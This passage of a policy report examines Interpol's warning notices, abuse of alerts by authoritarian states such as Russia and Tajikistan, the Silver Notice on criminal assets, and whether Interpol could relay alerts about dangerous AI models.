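| What it must contain | The person's identity, the facts, the charge, the penalty and a reference to the warrant | Enough detail about the threat to make the alert relevant | Enough detail about the method or objects to prevent similar crimes or match them |

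Only a national law enforcement authority can declare an object, event or method an imminent threat for an Orange Notice, so a health regulator that discovers a poisoned medicine would have to persuade the police to adopt its assessment. If the notice concerns a person, an international body can make the assessment instead.

The requirements for a Purple Notice depend on whether police are still investigating. If the case is closed, police must know the offender's method in detail, and it must be complex or different from known methods. If the case is open, the offence must be serious and must draw attention to a specific method, object or hiding place. Neither set of requirements includes an imminent threat.

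When the General Secretariat publishes a warning on its own initiative, as it seems to have done with the vaccines, it must meet the same conditions as a national bureau and get the consent of whoever supplied the information. It must also make sure the notice will not interfere with a request a member has already made.

Interpol's rules also forbid it to publish any notice that could harm its own interests or those of its members, which could cause trouble in an emergency. A warning about contaminated medicine from a particular country would almost certainly hurt that country's exporters. Read strictly, the rule would block some of the most useful warnings, so staff presumably weigh the harm to members against the danger to the public.

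Once Interpol publishes a notice, every national bureau must pass it to the relevant authorities in its country as soon as possible. This applies to warnings as well as Red Notices. Bureaus must also send back any information that could help, and tell the General Secretariat if they learn anything that casts doubt on whether the notice meets the rules.

### Making a warning public and ending it

A public version of the notice needs the prior consent of the country or body that supplied the information. That consent must specify what Interpol may release, how and to whom. The release must serve a purpose such as alerting people or asking for their help, and must respect the rights of anyone concerned. If another country's bureau wants to publish the notice, it must get the General Secretariat's permission, copy the information exactly and keep it up to date.

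The requesting bureau can suspend a warning for up to six months if it gives its reasons. It must withdraw a warning that has served its purpose or no longer meets the conditions. The General Secretariat must cancel a notice that no longer meets the conditions, even if the bureau does nothing.

When the threat in an Orange Notice is no longer imminent, the General Secretariat can also replace the notice with a different kind after consulting the requesting bureau. For example, an Orange Notice about a new type of letter bomb could become a Purple Notice after police catch the sender, because somebody else might copy the design.

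### Printed bomblets and live ants

None of the Purple Notices in INTERPOL's 2026 article on criminal innovation is about a method that uses AI. The closest example involves 3D printing, another technology that has become cheap and easy to use.

New Zealand police asked for that notice in November 2025, after they seized 3D-printed bomblets at an address near Wellington. The bomblets were a type that can be fitted to drones, and they contained metal fragments, probably meant as shrapnel. Police also found printed firearms and gun parts. Printed guns were already familiar to police, but an Interpol analyst believed this was the first discovery of printed bomblets for drones together with everything needed to detonate them.

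Police in other countries can use such a notice without knowing anything about the New Zealand suspects. An officer who has read it and finds odd plastic casings and metal scraps while searching a garage is more likely to recognise them and call a bomb disposal team. The same description could interest someone who wants to build a bomb, which is a good reason to restrict the full notice to police.

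Kenya requested a Purple Notice about ant smuggling. In April 2025, its police arrested two people in a hotel room with more than 5,000 live giant harvester ants, which collectors keep as pets. The smugglers had packed the ants with cotton wool in 2,244 test tubes and syringes, which could keep them alive for up to two months and were designed to get past airport security. A customs officer who has read the notice knows that a suitcase full of such tubes may contain live ants.

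Some governments also want to warn the public. Colombia's bureau regularly releases simplified versions of Purple Notices. It requested a Purple Notice after police in Cali stopped a bus passenger who appeared to be pregnant but was carrying 5,600 doses of cocaine in a fake latex belly.

A warning can also precede a joint operation. In February 2026 Interpol published a Purple Notice about criminals who pose as modelling agencies and force the people they recruit to make sexual content for subscription websites. That May, investigators worked together to look for such networks and produced dozens of leads, according to INTERPOL's *Police 'hackathon' identifies sexual exploitation networks on content subscription sites*. The notice may have helped them decide what to look for, but they found the leads by searching the sites.

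### A few dozen Orange Notices a year

Interpol publishes far more Red Notices than warnings.

| Year | Red | Orange | Purple | Red Notices for each warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11,094 | 39 | 130 | 66 |
| 2021 | 10,776 | 45 | 107 | 71 |
| 2022 | 11,282 | 43 | 101 | 78 |
| 2023 | 12,260 | 17 | 72 | 138 |
| 2024 | 15,548 | 43 | 68 | 140 |

The number of Red Notices rose by 40 per cent between 2020 and 2024, while the number of Purple Notices fell by almost half. Red Notices rose again in 2025, to 19,568, according to Grossman Young's *Turkish Announcement on the Return of Internationally Wanted Suspects Raises Questions*. Interpol had published 25 Purple Notices in 2026 when its article on innovation appeared, and 820 from all years were still active.

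The comparison exaggerates the difference in usefulness, because Interpol needs a separate Red Notice for each fugitive, while one Purple Notice can describe a method that thousands of criminals use. The table also leaves out the warnings that bureaus can send out directly as orange and purple diffusions.

Orange Notices are rare enough that a bureau, which receives fewer than one a week, can have an officer read each of them properly. That would be impossible with ordinary messages. But because the notices are rare, many officers will have little experience of handling one.

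### The damage from a false warning

A Red Notice is useful for persecution because it is tied to a person's name, so border officers find it when they check that person's passport. Officers checking a dissident's passport wouldn't find a warning about test tubes full of ants, and such a warning isn't a request to arrest anyone.

This protection no longer applies when an Orange Notice names someone. The sender then needs an assessment that the person is an imminent threat or is about to commit a particularly serious crime. The assessment can rest on earlier convictions or "other reasonable grounds", and the sender doesn't need an arrest warrant. A government whose case is too weak for a Red Notice might therefore try to present a critic as a danger to the public.

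A warning that names no one can still point to a group. For example, a government could describe the way a religious minority collects donations abroad as a method of financing terrorism. The neutrality rule covers warnings too, but to apply it, Interpol's staff would have to recognise the minority from the description.

False warnings about products can hurt companies. If a bureau wrongly reports that a batch of vaccine is counterfeit, customs officers may hold the shipment while the vials get too warm and clinics cancel appointments. The manufacturer may prove within a day that the batch was genuine, but by then some buyers may have switched to a competitor, perhaps one from the country that sent the report. The damage could come even faster in financial markets. Gherson's *INTERPOL UPDATE* describes a Purple Notice about an emerging cryptocurrency fraud, and a mistaken public warning like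 that could start a rush to sell a legitimate currency.

Interpol's rules require police to check with the bureau that supplied information that it is still accurate before using it to detain someone or take other coercive measures. But police may act before the check is complete if their own law allows it, and in an emergency they probably would. A public warning is harder to correct, because others repeat it. If the vaccine warning had been wrong, Interpol would have had to reach 194 police forces and also the regulators that had passed it on, such as the one in the Philippines.

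False alarms also make people less likely to act on the next warning, but they can be hard to identify. If no fake vaccines turn up in a country after an alert, the criminals may never have planned to sell any there, or they may have stayed away because police and buyers were watching. Interpol made the effect of its warning harder to judge by crediting it with a raid that had already happened. Interpol could get better evidence by asking each bureau, a few weeks after an Orange Notice, who received the warning and whether anyone opened a case or stopped a shipment because of it.

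## Russia after 2022 and the misuse of alerts by authoritarian states

On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Britain's home secretary announced that she and her counterparts in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had asked Interpol to suspend Russia, according to The Kyiv Independent's *UK continues to lead effort to suspend Russia from Interpol* (2022). Interpol declined, saying four days later that its constitution has no provision for suspending or expelling a member. Russia would stay connected, but Interpol would place its national bureau under corrective measures, which are extra checks and restrictions.

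### What Moscow's bureau had to do

The main new restriction was on diffusions, the alerts that a bureau sends directly to other countries. A case from the previous December shows why. Italian police detained Eugene Lavrenchuk, a Ukrainian theatre and opera director, as he was about to fly home from Naples. Russia had sent a diffusion accusing him of fraud at a Moscow theatre he had run until 2014. Lavrenchuk, who says he used to openly call Vladimir Putin a criminal, spent 35 days in jail and another two months under house arrest. Interpol eventually removed the alert because it considered the case political, according to *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*, by the French investigative outlet Disclose.

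From 10 March 2022 Moscow's bureau had to send every diffusion to the General Secretariat, which would pass on only those that complied with Interpol's rules. Red Notices already went through this check. INTERPOL's *Ukraine* (2022) explains that the Secretary General took the decision and the Executive Committee endorsed it. Interpol acted quickly partly because Ukraine's bureau had disconnected from the network and could no longer monitor messages.

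Disclose reports that about three months later Interpol extended the measures to all emails written by Russian police. It is unclear whether staff had to approve each message beforehand or only monitored the traffic, though later cases suggest they only monitored it.

Russia objected to the measures. In March 2024 its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, told the state news agency TASS that the West was drawing Interpol into political games and wanted to strip Russia of its membership. The Council of the EU has pointed out that Executive Committee members are supposed to act in Interpol's interest and do not represent their own countries.

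### Corrective measures in other countries

According to *Corrective Measures and the Problem of Transparency at INTERPOL* (Magri, Bromund and Grossman, 2026), Interpol can re-examine and delete individual records, withdraw access from individual users, or act against a whole bureau. It can supervise the bureau, send an assessment team or suspend the bureau's right to process data. A suspension of more than three months needs the Executive Committee's approval. Interpol cannot suspend a country's membership, but it can remove most of its practical benefits.

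Syria was under corrective measures from December 2012 and remained a member throughout. INTERPOL (2021) announced that it had lifted the measures in October 2021, after the Damascus bureau improved its handling of data and its staff received more training. Syria, Russia and Belarus were among six countries on an internal list of those under measures in April 2025, so Interpol had apparently reinstated Syria's. Interpol had also given a total of six in May 2024, according to *Fighting back against transnational repression* (Efstathiou, 2026), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe.

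Interpol describes the measures as guidance for members, not punishment. It told the British parliament that in at least one case a country's non-compliant requests fell "to practically zero" within a year. In July 2025 one of its legal officials described a bureau, possibly the same country's, where 30 to 40 per cent of notices over six months had broken the rules, many of them aimed at activists and critics. After corrective measures, the figure reportedly fell to zero within two years.

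These results are encouraging, but Interpol chose the examples and did not name the countries. A bureau that stops submitting bad notices may also have switched to messages, which would not appear in the figures.

### What changed in 2025

In January 2025 Vitalii Kasap, who headed international cooperation in Ukraine's national police, said Interpol's General Secretariat was still reviewing all of Russia's requests, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Interpol blocks russian requests since start of full-scale invasion* (2025). The same month, Interpol staff responsible for corrective measures wrote in an internal memo that Russia was committing "flagrant violations". Russian police were sending messages about notices and diffusions that Interpol had already rejected, and about people who had criticised the Russian authorities or the war.

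Interpol then eased the measures, probably after April, when Russia was still on the internal list. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026) says the BBC reported that Interpol had quietly dropped some of the original restrictions during 2025. Disclose's articles differ on how far this went. One says Interpol eased the checks on Moscow, while another, *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*, says it reduced the checks and lifted the measures introduced after the invasion.

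The Council of Europe's assembly took the more cautious view in a resolution of June 2026, expressing deep concern that the Executive Committee had partially lifted the measures (PACE, 2026). Khomenko, Goncharenko and colleagues (2026) had proposed a passage that mentioned only "allegations" of this. The assembly removed that word without giving new evidence.

Even specialists are unsure which measures still apply. Tatlow (2026) reports in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* that Charlie Magri, a lawyer who used to work at Interpol, said in December 2026 that the measures might have been at least partly lifted. A partial easing fits the evidence best, but Interpol has not explained which checks it dropped or what had improved since its staff wrote the January memo, although it gave reasons when it lifted the measures on Syria.

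### The leaked files

Most of what outsiders know about Russia's conduct under the measures comes from a whistleblower. On 26 January 2026 Disclose and the BBC published their analysis of thousands of internal Interpol files. These included confidential reports, messages between national bureaus, memos from supervisory staff and tables of active notices by country. Interpol does not publish country figures, so the tables gave outsiders their first ranking of countries by active notices.

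In September 2024 Russia had 4,817 active Red Notices, more than any other country. Peru had 4,457 and Tajikistan 3,493, while China ranked seventh and Turkey ninth. Interpol told Disclose that about 86,000 Red Notices were active worldwide, so Russia accounted for roughly 6 per cent of them. Russia also had 5,240 red diffusions in circulation.

The ranking is a poor measure of misuse. Large countries have more fugitives, and some governments use Interpol for cases that others would handle through regional systems or not pursue abroad. Peru's total was close to Russia's, but Disclose does not accuse Peru of persecuting dissidents. Tajikistan's figure is more surprising. The country has only about 10 million people, so it has one active Red Notice for every 2,900 inhabitants, compared with about one for every 30,000 in Russia.

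The files are incomplete. The tables count the notices that were active at one moment, including some that may have been years old, and do not show how many requests each country made. Some messages are requests for information, with no record of whether the other country provided it. Interpol did not answer Disclose's questions about Russia. It told the BBC that some of the accusations were based on misunderstandings of how the organisation and its files commission work, or contained factual errors.

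### A diffusion that should have gone through Lyon

Igor Pestrikov was a major shareholder in a Russian magnesium producer that the state wanted to take over. His wife and daughter are Ukrainian. In 2022 he refused to sell metal products to buyers chosen by the government. That June the authorities accused him of helping to misappropriate funds, and he fled to France.

Russia issued a diffusion against him. While it was active, banks froze his accounts and he could not rent a flat. He did not leave France for nearly two years. He complained to the files commission and learned seven months later, in April 2024, that Interpol had removed the alert. In its decision, the commission called the information from Russian police "formulaic" and found the case mostly political.

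Russia accused Pestrikov three months after Interpol began checking Russian diffusions before they went out. If the new procedure worked as announced, staff in Lyon examined and approved the diffusion against him. The charge was financial and Pestrikov was a businessman, so the staff may have seen little that looked political until he gave his side. More such checks would probably not have helped him unless the reviewers had also looked for evidence outside the Russian file.

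### Messages about an exiled journalist

Armen Aramyan co-founded Doxa, a student publication that covered the 2021 protests in support of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. In April 2022, a Russian court sentenced him to two years of community service for involving minors in dangerous activities, and he left the country before serving the sentence.

On 17 February 2023 Russia's Interpol bureau wrote to its counterparts in Armenia and Germany, asking them to search their population, immigration and criminal registers for a journalist and send any useful information about him. It did not mention his profession. German police declined to tell Disclose whether they had replied, citing data protection.

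The message did not ask for an arrest, so the receiving officers may have seen it as a routine enquiry. Aramyan said he doubted Russia expected Germany to hand over his address, but even small pieces of information could be useful to it. Other countries have given Russia more help. Turkey's bureau sent it detailed information about two of Putin's opponents, Lyubov Sobol and Gleb Karakulov. Karakulov had defected from Putin's security service after the invasion, and Russia was under corrective measures when it asked about him.

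The Aramyan and Karakulov exchanges both went through, although the measures are supposed to have covered messages since mid-2022. Interpol's staff evidently read some of these messages, since they complained about them in January 2025, but reading a message after the other country has received it does not protect anyone.

*The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (Magri and Bromund, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes how a government could use messages after losing a case. If Interpol refuses or deletes a Red Notice because it is political, the bureau that requested it can write to its counterparts the next day and ask them to arrest the same person on the same facts. Interpol's staff and the files commission will not normally see the request, and the person will probably never learn of it.

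Interpol members exchanged 27,525 notices and 30,015 diffusions in 2025, compared with tens of millions of messages. The restrictions on Russia gave Interpol staff more oversight of its messages than they have had over other countries' messages since the 2024 rule change. If Interpol has dropped its checks on Russian messages, those messages may now be as hard to supervise as any other country's.

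### A car that Belarus reported stolen

On 29 August 2024, police arrested Veronika Tsepkalo, a human rights activist and opponent of President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, as she was about to drive from Albania into Greece. They also seized her car, which someone had reported to Interpol as stolen. Belarus was already under corrective measures, but these had not stopped it from using a database that Interpol monitors less closely than it monitors Red Notices.

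Stolen-vehicle records are useful because a border officer can check a number plate or chassis number in seconds without reading a case file. Their brevity also gives a reviewer little evidence of political misuse, because a record about a car contains no speech, protest or political charge to which the neutrality rule might apply, even though the car may lead police to the dissident who drives it.

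Nearly two months after the trick became known, Interpol deleted 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from the database. Some of them may have been stolen, and there is no public evidence that all the owners were dissidents. But deleting so many suggests that Interpol no longer trusted these records as a group.

A country can also request a less serious type of notice. In 2019 Russia used a Blue Notice, which seeks information about someone, to alert American immigration authorities to Vitaly Bogomazov, an asylum applicant in Florida. The notice linked him to a killing, but the supposed victim was still alive, according to Russian court records that Efstathiou cites. The Americans arrested Bogomazov for overstaying his visa, so Russia got him detained without a Red Notice.

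### Requests for judges of the International Criminal Court

Interpol's checks worked better when Russia sought internationally known officials. Between January and April 2024, Interpol's staff blocked 14 Russian requests before they reached other members. Seven concerned judges of the International Criminal Court and its prosecutor, Karim Khan. Disclose describes these as apparent retaliation for the arrest warrant the court had issued for Putin a year earlier over the deportation of Ukrainian children.

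These were easy cases for the reviewers, who would have recognised the names and known about the warrant. Catching them shows little about how many requests for little-known exiles are approved.

Even a refusal may leave the person in doubt. According to the law firm IHR Advisors, which represents people who challenge Interpol alerts, a judge of the court learned only from third parties that Russia had probably issued a notice against him, and he now has to think carefully about every foreign trip. In July 2026 the parliamentary assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe called for people to be told when a notice names them. That would help people like the judge, but it would also warn real fugitives, so Interpol would need an exception for cases where a warning could help someone escape.

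### Tajikistan, Turkey, China and Japan

Interpol had not placed Tajikistan under corrective measures, according to Disclose's *Interpol turning blind eye to persecution by Tajik dictatorship*. The Tajik government says it is looking for Islamic State members, and some young Tajiks have joined the group's Central Asian branch. But Disclose identified at least 13 dissidents and Muslim citizens whom it believes Tajikistan pursued without good reason, besides the activist Shabnam Khudoydodova. She spent eight months in jail in Belarus after officers stopped her at the Polish border in 2015 on a Tajik Red Notice.

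Interpol removed that notice, and Poland gave her refuge. Poland also added her name to a separate Interpol counter-terrorism file, where it stayed from August 2019 to November 2022. She says police at European airports detained her three times between 2018 and 2023.

In another case, Tajikistan obtained Red Notices for the parents and children of one family, accusing them of fighting for Islamic State. The father supported a banned opposition party. A son spent 40 days in a European prison before the files commission found in October 2023 that Tajikistan had provided no precise information about his involvement with Islamic State. Interpol's rules require an active and meaningful link in such cases, so reviewers might have noticed the missing details before publication.

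Turkey was not under corrective measures either, although the General Secretariat wrote in January 2025 that the share of non-compliant files from Turkey remained higher than for most countries. Interpol has not explained how high a country's share must be before it imposes measures.

Cancelling a Red Notice can achieve little once a country has detained someone, as the case of Idris Hasan, a Uyghur who campaigned for his people's rights, again shows. Moroccan police arrested him at Casablanca airport in July 2021 on a Chinese Red Notice. Interpol cancelled the notice in August, but Morocco held him for 43 months, far longer than Thailand held Hakeem al-Araibi. China says it follows Interpol's rules.

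Democracies sometimes misuse the system too. In 2012, Japan obtained a Red Notice for the anti-whaling activist Paul Watson over the alleged boarding of a Japanese ship in the Southern Ocean two years earlier. Police in Greenland arrested him in July 2024, and he spent five months in prison before Denmark refused to extradite him. Interpol acknowledged "the political elements" of the case only in June 2025. The charges included assault, an ordinary crime, so the difficulty was probably deciding whether the political elements predominated. Watson's case suggests that Interpol staff cannot judge a request only by whether the government that sent it is democratic.

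### How many Russian alerts are abusive?

Over the past decade, at least 700 people wanted by Russia complained to the files commission, and at least 400 of them got a Red Notice or diffusion cancelled, according to journalists' figures in Free Russia Forum's *Interpol Shared Travel Data of Russians Living Abroad with Russia* (2026). No other country attracted as many complaints. But the success rate of about 57 per cent is close to the commission's recent figure of about 60 per cent for its decisions on deletion requests about all countries, though the two are not strictly comparable because some of the 700 complaints may have been inadmissible or still pending.

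The leaked documents also show that the commission reviewed 194 Russian files in 2024 and found that nearly half broke Interpol's rules, though one of Disclose's articles describes them as complaints lodged that year. Interpol also refused or cancelled 194 Red Notices and wanted-person diffusions under the neutrality rule in 2024, but that is an unrelated figure covering requests from every member country.

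The Russian files do not show what share of the country's alerts are abusive. The rate of one half (97 of 194) is based only on people who knew about an alert, had a reason to complain and could usually afford a lawyer. Dividing 97 by the roughly 10,000 Russian Red Notices and red diffusions in circulation that September gives about 1 per cent, but this assumes that every unchallenged alert was proper, and many people discover an alert only when police stop them.

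A sound estimate of misuse would have to start with all the requests a country made in a given period, including those Interpol refused. Independent reviewers could then examine a random sample, using outside evidence such as asylum decisions as well as the police files. They would have to separate political cases from those with missing documents, and to sample messages separately, since Interpol reviews so few of them. Applying the same method to several countries would show whether Russia misuses the system at a higher rate than others or simply uses it more.

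Interpol has most of the necessary records but says its data rules prevent it from publishing figures for individual countries. Magri wants it to publish at least the number of Red Notices by country. These totals would not identify any suspect, so privacy seems a weak reason to withhold them. Interpol's better argument is that publicity could politicise the process, because members might treat any ranking as a list of offenders.

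### Suspension or continued access

William Browder, an investor whose lawyer Sergei Magnitsky died in Russian custody after exposing a corruption scheme, told a UK parliamentary committee that Russia had sought him through Interpol eight times since 2013. Interpol eventually rejected every request, but Browder said Russia had faced no consequences. Sending another request takes a government little effort, while the person it names may spend months in jail or legal proceedings.

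After the leak, Amnesty International's *Misuse of Interpol Red Notices to Target Dissidents a Grave Institutional Failure* (2026) called on Interpol to be willing to suspend countries that misuse its processes. A British parliamentary committee had asked the government in 2025 to press for systematic abusers to be suspended, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Rhys Davies featured in Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights report* (2025). Magri and colleagues argue that corrective measures often treat abuse as a mistake. Training can help officers who misunderstand the rules, but it will not stop a government that understands them and wants to persecute someone.

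Interpol replies that cutting off any member would help criminals. In a 2022 statement, it said that police leaders around the world had asked to keep cooperating with Russia, and that members had already made nearly 60,000 checks that year against data supplied by Russia. The figure counts checks rather than matches, so it shows that police used the data but not how many criminals they caught. The general argument is still strong, because suspending a member would also affect ordinary murder cases.

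Suspension would also leave some problems unsolved. Interpol would have to decide separately what to do with thousands of existing Russian alerts. Moscow could still ask friendly governments for help directly, and Efstathiou reports that Russia and Belarus grant more than 80 per cent of each other's extradition requests. A consistent policy might also affect many other members. Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, classed about 58 per cent of Interpol's members as partly free or not free in 2022. Most of them may not persistently abuse alerts, but Interpol would have to publish comparable figures to show where it had drawn the line.

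Interpol could instead restrict what a persistently abusive country sends, while still letting it receive warnings, search databases and answer other countries' requests. Interpol staff would have to approve each of the country's requests about a named person, including those in ordinary messages, before anyone else saw it. They would also check its records of vehicles and other property that could lead police to a person. These checks would have given staff a chance to stop the messages about Aramyan and the entry for Tsepkalo's car. They would not have stopped the diffusion for Pestrikov unless staff had examined it more carefully.

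That work would need more staff. Sandra Grossman told Tatlow that the departments that check for abuse are slow because Interpol gives them too little money or priority. The Council of Europe's assembly asked governments to increase their funding. It also called on Interpol to keep measures in place until a country had shown sustained, independently verified compliance.

Magri and colleagues want Interpol to publish a register of countries under corrective measures and the restrictions on each. An Interpol spokesperson told Tatlow that secrecy encourages those countries to cooperate, and that disclosure could damage police relationships in other areas. But Interpol named Russia and Syria, and police cooperation with both continued. A register would also help the officers who receive requests. If German police knew that Russia's messages were under special supervision, they might ask why Russia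 wanted a young man's address before searching their records for it.

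## The 2026 Hong Kong assembly and whether Interpol could carry AI alerts

In January 2025 Russia, still under corrective measures, joined 51 other countries and territories in a trial of Interpol's newest alert, the Silver Notice, which seeks information about criminal assets. On 30 November 2026 the General Assembly, meeting in Hong Kong, voted unanimously to make the notice permanent. On 3 December, the last day of the meeting, it passed a resolution on the use of AI in cybercrime and terrorism. About 740 delegates from some 160 countries attended, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Hong Kong hosts INTERPOL General Assembly for the first time* (2026).

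### Eleven years to a new colour

According to INTERPOL's *Outcomes of the Expert Working Group on Asset Tracing and Recovery* (2023), the assembly first resolved to create a Silver Notice in 2015.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The assembly resolves to create a Silver Notice |
| Late 2023 | In Vienna, it approves a pilot and asks an expert group to design the conditions and safeguards |
| 2024 | In Glasgow, it approves the pilot again, probably in its finished form |
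| 10 January 2025 | Interpol publishes the first Silver Notice |
| November 2025 | In Marrakesh, the assembly continues the pilot for another year |
| 30 November 2026 | In Hong Kong, it makes the notice permanent |

Eight of the eleven years passed before the assembly approved a pilot. The expert group, which Italy chairs, then took about a year to prepare it. Progress was faster after 2023 partly because the assembly had set a deadline. INTERPOL's *GA-2025-93-RES-02* (2025) restates the pilot's two-year limit, so the Hong Kong meeting was the last chance to decide before the pilot ended.

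Members could manage without the notice in the meantime, because one national bureau could still ask another about a suspect's house or bank account in an ordinary message.

### Limits, safeguards and results

The pilot's 52 participants could together request up to 500 Silver Notices and Diffusions, according to INTERPOL (2025). Interpol divided the total equally, giving each participant fewer than ten. Notices went to all 196 members, and countries outside the pilot could answer them. Interpol did not publish extracts on its website.

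The requesting country also had to supply "sufficient judicial data" about the crime, including evidence linking it to the assets. The law firm Macfarlanes, which describes this condition in *Interpol launches Silver Notices and framework targeting the proceeds of crime*, thought the safeguards mostly repeated Interpol's existing rules.

The review task force checked every request before it went out. Red Notice Monitor's *At 2025 General Assembly INTERPOL Releases Four Approved Resolutions* reports that staff asked whether other countries could act on the information, whether the request complied with Interpol's rules and whether it met the pilot's own conditions. Silver Diffusions went through the same review, a stricter procedure than the one for wanted-person diffusions, which other bureaus receive before the review ends.

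By November 2025 Interpol had published 133 notices and 35 diffusions. It knew of 1,800 responses, about 11 per request, including those that found nothing. The assembly voted 127 to 0, with four abstentions, to continue the pilot, and 81 countries were taking part at some point in 2026, according to INTERPOL's *Silver Notice*.

When the pilot ended, participants had made more than 300 requests about assets worth $2.5 billion. Police had traced or identified more than $55 million, about 2 per cent of the amount sought, according to ABC News' *Interpol adds Silver Notice to track criminal assets across borders* (2026). None of these assets count as recovered, because the country seeking them must still ask the country where they were found to freeze or confiscate them.

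Some requests brought quick results. The first notice, which Italy requested for a senior mafia figure, led to more than $1.7 million in assets in Brazil, including cattle. A European country was looking for more than $18 million that a former official had misappropriated, and Australian police located over a quarter of it in less than a month. These two cases account for about a tenth of everything police traced during the pilot.

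Interpol chose these examples, and outsiders have little other evidence. The International Bar Association's *Silver bullet or Trojan Horse?* warned early on that Interpol might not publish its review of the pilot, which could leave cases of misuse undiscovered. Red Notice Monitor found that the report behind the 2025 vote was not public. A useful evaluation would include how many requests the task force refused, which countries they came from, and how many people complained.

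### Why lawyers distrust the Silver Notice

Russia, China and the United Arab Emirates were in the Silver Notice pilot. In *INTERPOL publishes first Silver Notice*, Howard Kennedy predicted that such governments would invent charges against dissidents or businesspeople, as they had done with Red Notices, to seize their property abroad.

Ben Keith, a barrister who represents people challenging Interpol alerts, told Tatlow that a Silver Notice has fewer checks than a Red Notice and is "easier to get and harder to remove". He agreed that it would help police trace assets. But he said a notice could lead banks to freeze or close accounts immediately, while removing it could take months or years, by which time the person might be bankrupt.

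Keith's claim about fewer checks is hard to assess because the task force reviews both kinds of notice before publication. He may mean that evidence linking someone to an asset is easier to produce than an arrest warrant. His point about delay is stronger, because someone who cannot pay the rent cannot wait out the files commission's long delays.

The pilot also limited the harm any one government could do by allowing it only a handful of requests. Interpol presented this cap and the ban on public extracts as conditions of the pilot, so they may not apply to the permanent notice.

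### What the AI resolution asks

The resolution of 3 December recommends that members cooperate more closely against AI-enabled crime and terrorism and use Interpol's support to improve their technical skills and organisation. It also recommends that they share more intelligence and work with technology companies and AI developers to detect and fight these crimes. This summary comes from *香江畔共绘全球安全“同心圆”* (奚 and 肖, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

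The part about developers could matter most in practice. A company that runs a chatbot can see which account asked for help with a thousand phishing emails, while police usually see only the emails. But the leading developers are in a few countries, so a detective elsewhere would have to approach a foreign company directly or go through the national bureau in the company's country, and a recommendation does not oblige the company to answer.

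Interpol officials in Hong Kong described AI as a tool for both criminals and police. According to Legal Daily's *通过多项决议加强合作应对人工智能衍生犯罪* (2026), Neal Jetton, Interpol's cybercrime director, said AI had made cybercrime easier to commit and that he expected more of it. The head of counter-terrorism said terrorist groups were using AI to mass-produce propaganda. She also described a joint operation in which 11 countries used AI to sort more than 100,000 images. They identified 126 people with suspected links to terrorism and discovered an online group planning to attack a school in Southeast Asia.

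In all these examples, a person uses AI to commit a crime or to investigate one. The recommendations do not create a new kind of alert or cover an AI system that causes harm when no criminal is involved.

### Rules for Interpol's own use of AI

A year earlier, Interpol had begun to regulate the use of AI on police data. On 17 December 2025, its Committee on the Processing of Data adopted a definition of AI systems and a set of "principle-based provisions" on processing data with them. Interpol's scientific adviser on the project, writing on the website of Politecnico di Torino, an Italian university, said the work had taken more than a year. The post does not list the principles.

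The committee answers to the General Assembly, which adopts Interpol's data rules, so the provisions may have needed the assembly's approval to take effect. They will matter for Nexus, the new messaging system, which uses AI. If software mistranslates an urgent warning or files it as routine, someone has to be responsible for the mistake.

The rules could therefore affect how reliably Interpol passes on a warning about a dangerous AI model, but they don't affect whether it may send one.

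### The dispute over Hong Kong as host

Hong Kong's police force is a sub-bureau of China's national bureau. According to Keith (2026), the territory's authorities have issued arrest warrants and bounties for at least 19 pro-democracy activists abroad. He called the choice of host "a terrible idea" and argued that the meeting would lend legitimacy to a government that treats peaceful political expression as a crime. Interpol says journalists and civil society are welcome at its assemblies, but Keith wrote that those who had criticised Hong Kong would risk arrest if they attended.

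Exile groups lobbied the governments sending delegates. British and Canadian patrons of Hong Kong Watch, a campaign group, wrote to ministers in both countries. They wanted Interpol to publish the number of rejected Red Notices by country, set up a screening process that outsiders could audit, and promise that Red Notices would not target recognised victims of repression abroad. They also noted that Britain had recently convicted two men of spying on Hong Kong activists from the territory's trade office in London. The Hong Kong Committee in Norway wrote an open letter to the Norwegian justice ministry and police directorate.

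John Lee, Hong Kong's chief executive, said the meeting showed that the city could host major international events. In his view, China's support and the city's foreign connections make it a "super connector" between police forces. Lee told the assembly that software developed in Hong Kong was the "core engine" of an Interpol operation involving nearly 50 jurisdictions. The operation took down or blocked more than 50,000 phishing links, over 70 per cent of them before criminals could use them.

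Lee called this approach "proactive disruption". Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *Hong Kong becomes China's security "super-connector"*, find the phrase worrying, because in China it can mean intervening when the authorities only suspect a crime. The phrase covers both blocking a fake banking website early and detaining a person early, though detention does far more harm if the police are wrong.

An Interpol source told Tatlow and Feng that members vote on where to hold an assembly, and that the choice is not an endorsement of the host's policing. Governments critical of China evidently found the meeting useful. Legal Daily reported that Graeme Biggar, head of Britain's National Crime Agency, attended and said such exchanges build understanding and trust between countries.

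This addresses the complaint about legitimacy better than the complaint about access. Some of the journalists and lawyers most likely to question the Silver Notice had good reason to stay away from the meeting that made it permanent. The assembly would also set the rules for AI alerts if Interpol carried them, and its next meeting is in Doha.

### What Interpol could offer an AI channel

National bureaus can already request an Orange Notice about a dangerous model or a Purple Notice about a new way of misusing one, so AI alerts would not have to wait eleven years for their own notice colour.

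Interpol's membership would be very hard to reproduce. The United States, China, Russia and Ukraine all took part in the Silver Notice pilot, even though Russia and Ukraine were at war. A new AI organisation would have to persuade each government to join, appoint an office and install a secure connection. Interpol has already done this in 196 countries, and its operations rooms are open at night.

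Interpol also works with companies. Pharmaceutical firms supplied pictures for the vaccine warning, airlines can check passport numbers against its database, and cybersecurity companies have agreements to share threat data with it. An AI developer could not request a notice, but Interpol can publish a warning on its own initiative if whoever supplied the information consents. An agreement like those with cybersecurity companies could let developers report a theft of model weights to Interpol and their own government at the same time.

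Such a theft would normally be a cybercrime, which Interpol already works on. In 2025 the assembly voted 134 to none, with five abstentions, to encourage members to ratify the United Nations convention on cybercrime. In the same resolution, it welcomed the convention's recognition of Interpol's channels.

### Accidents, armies and expertise

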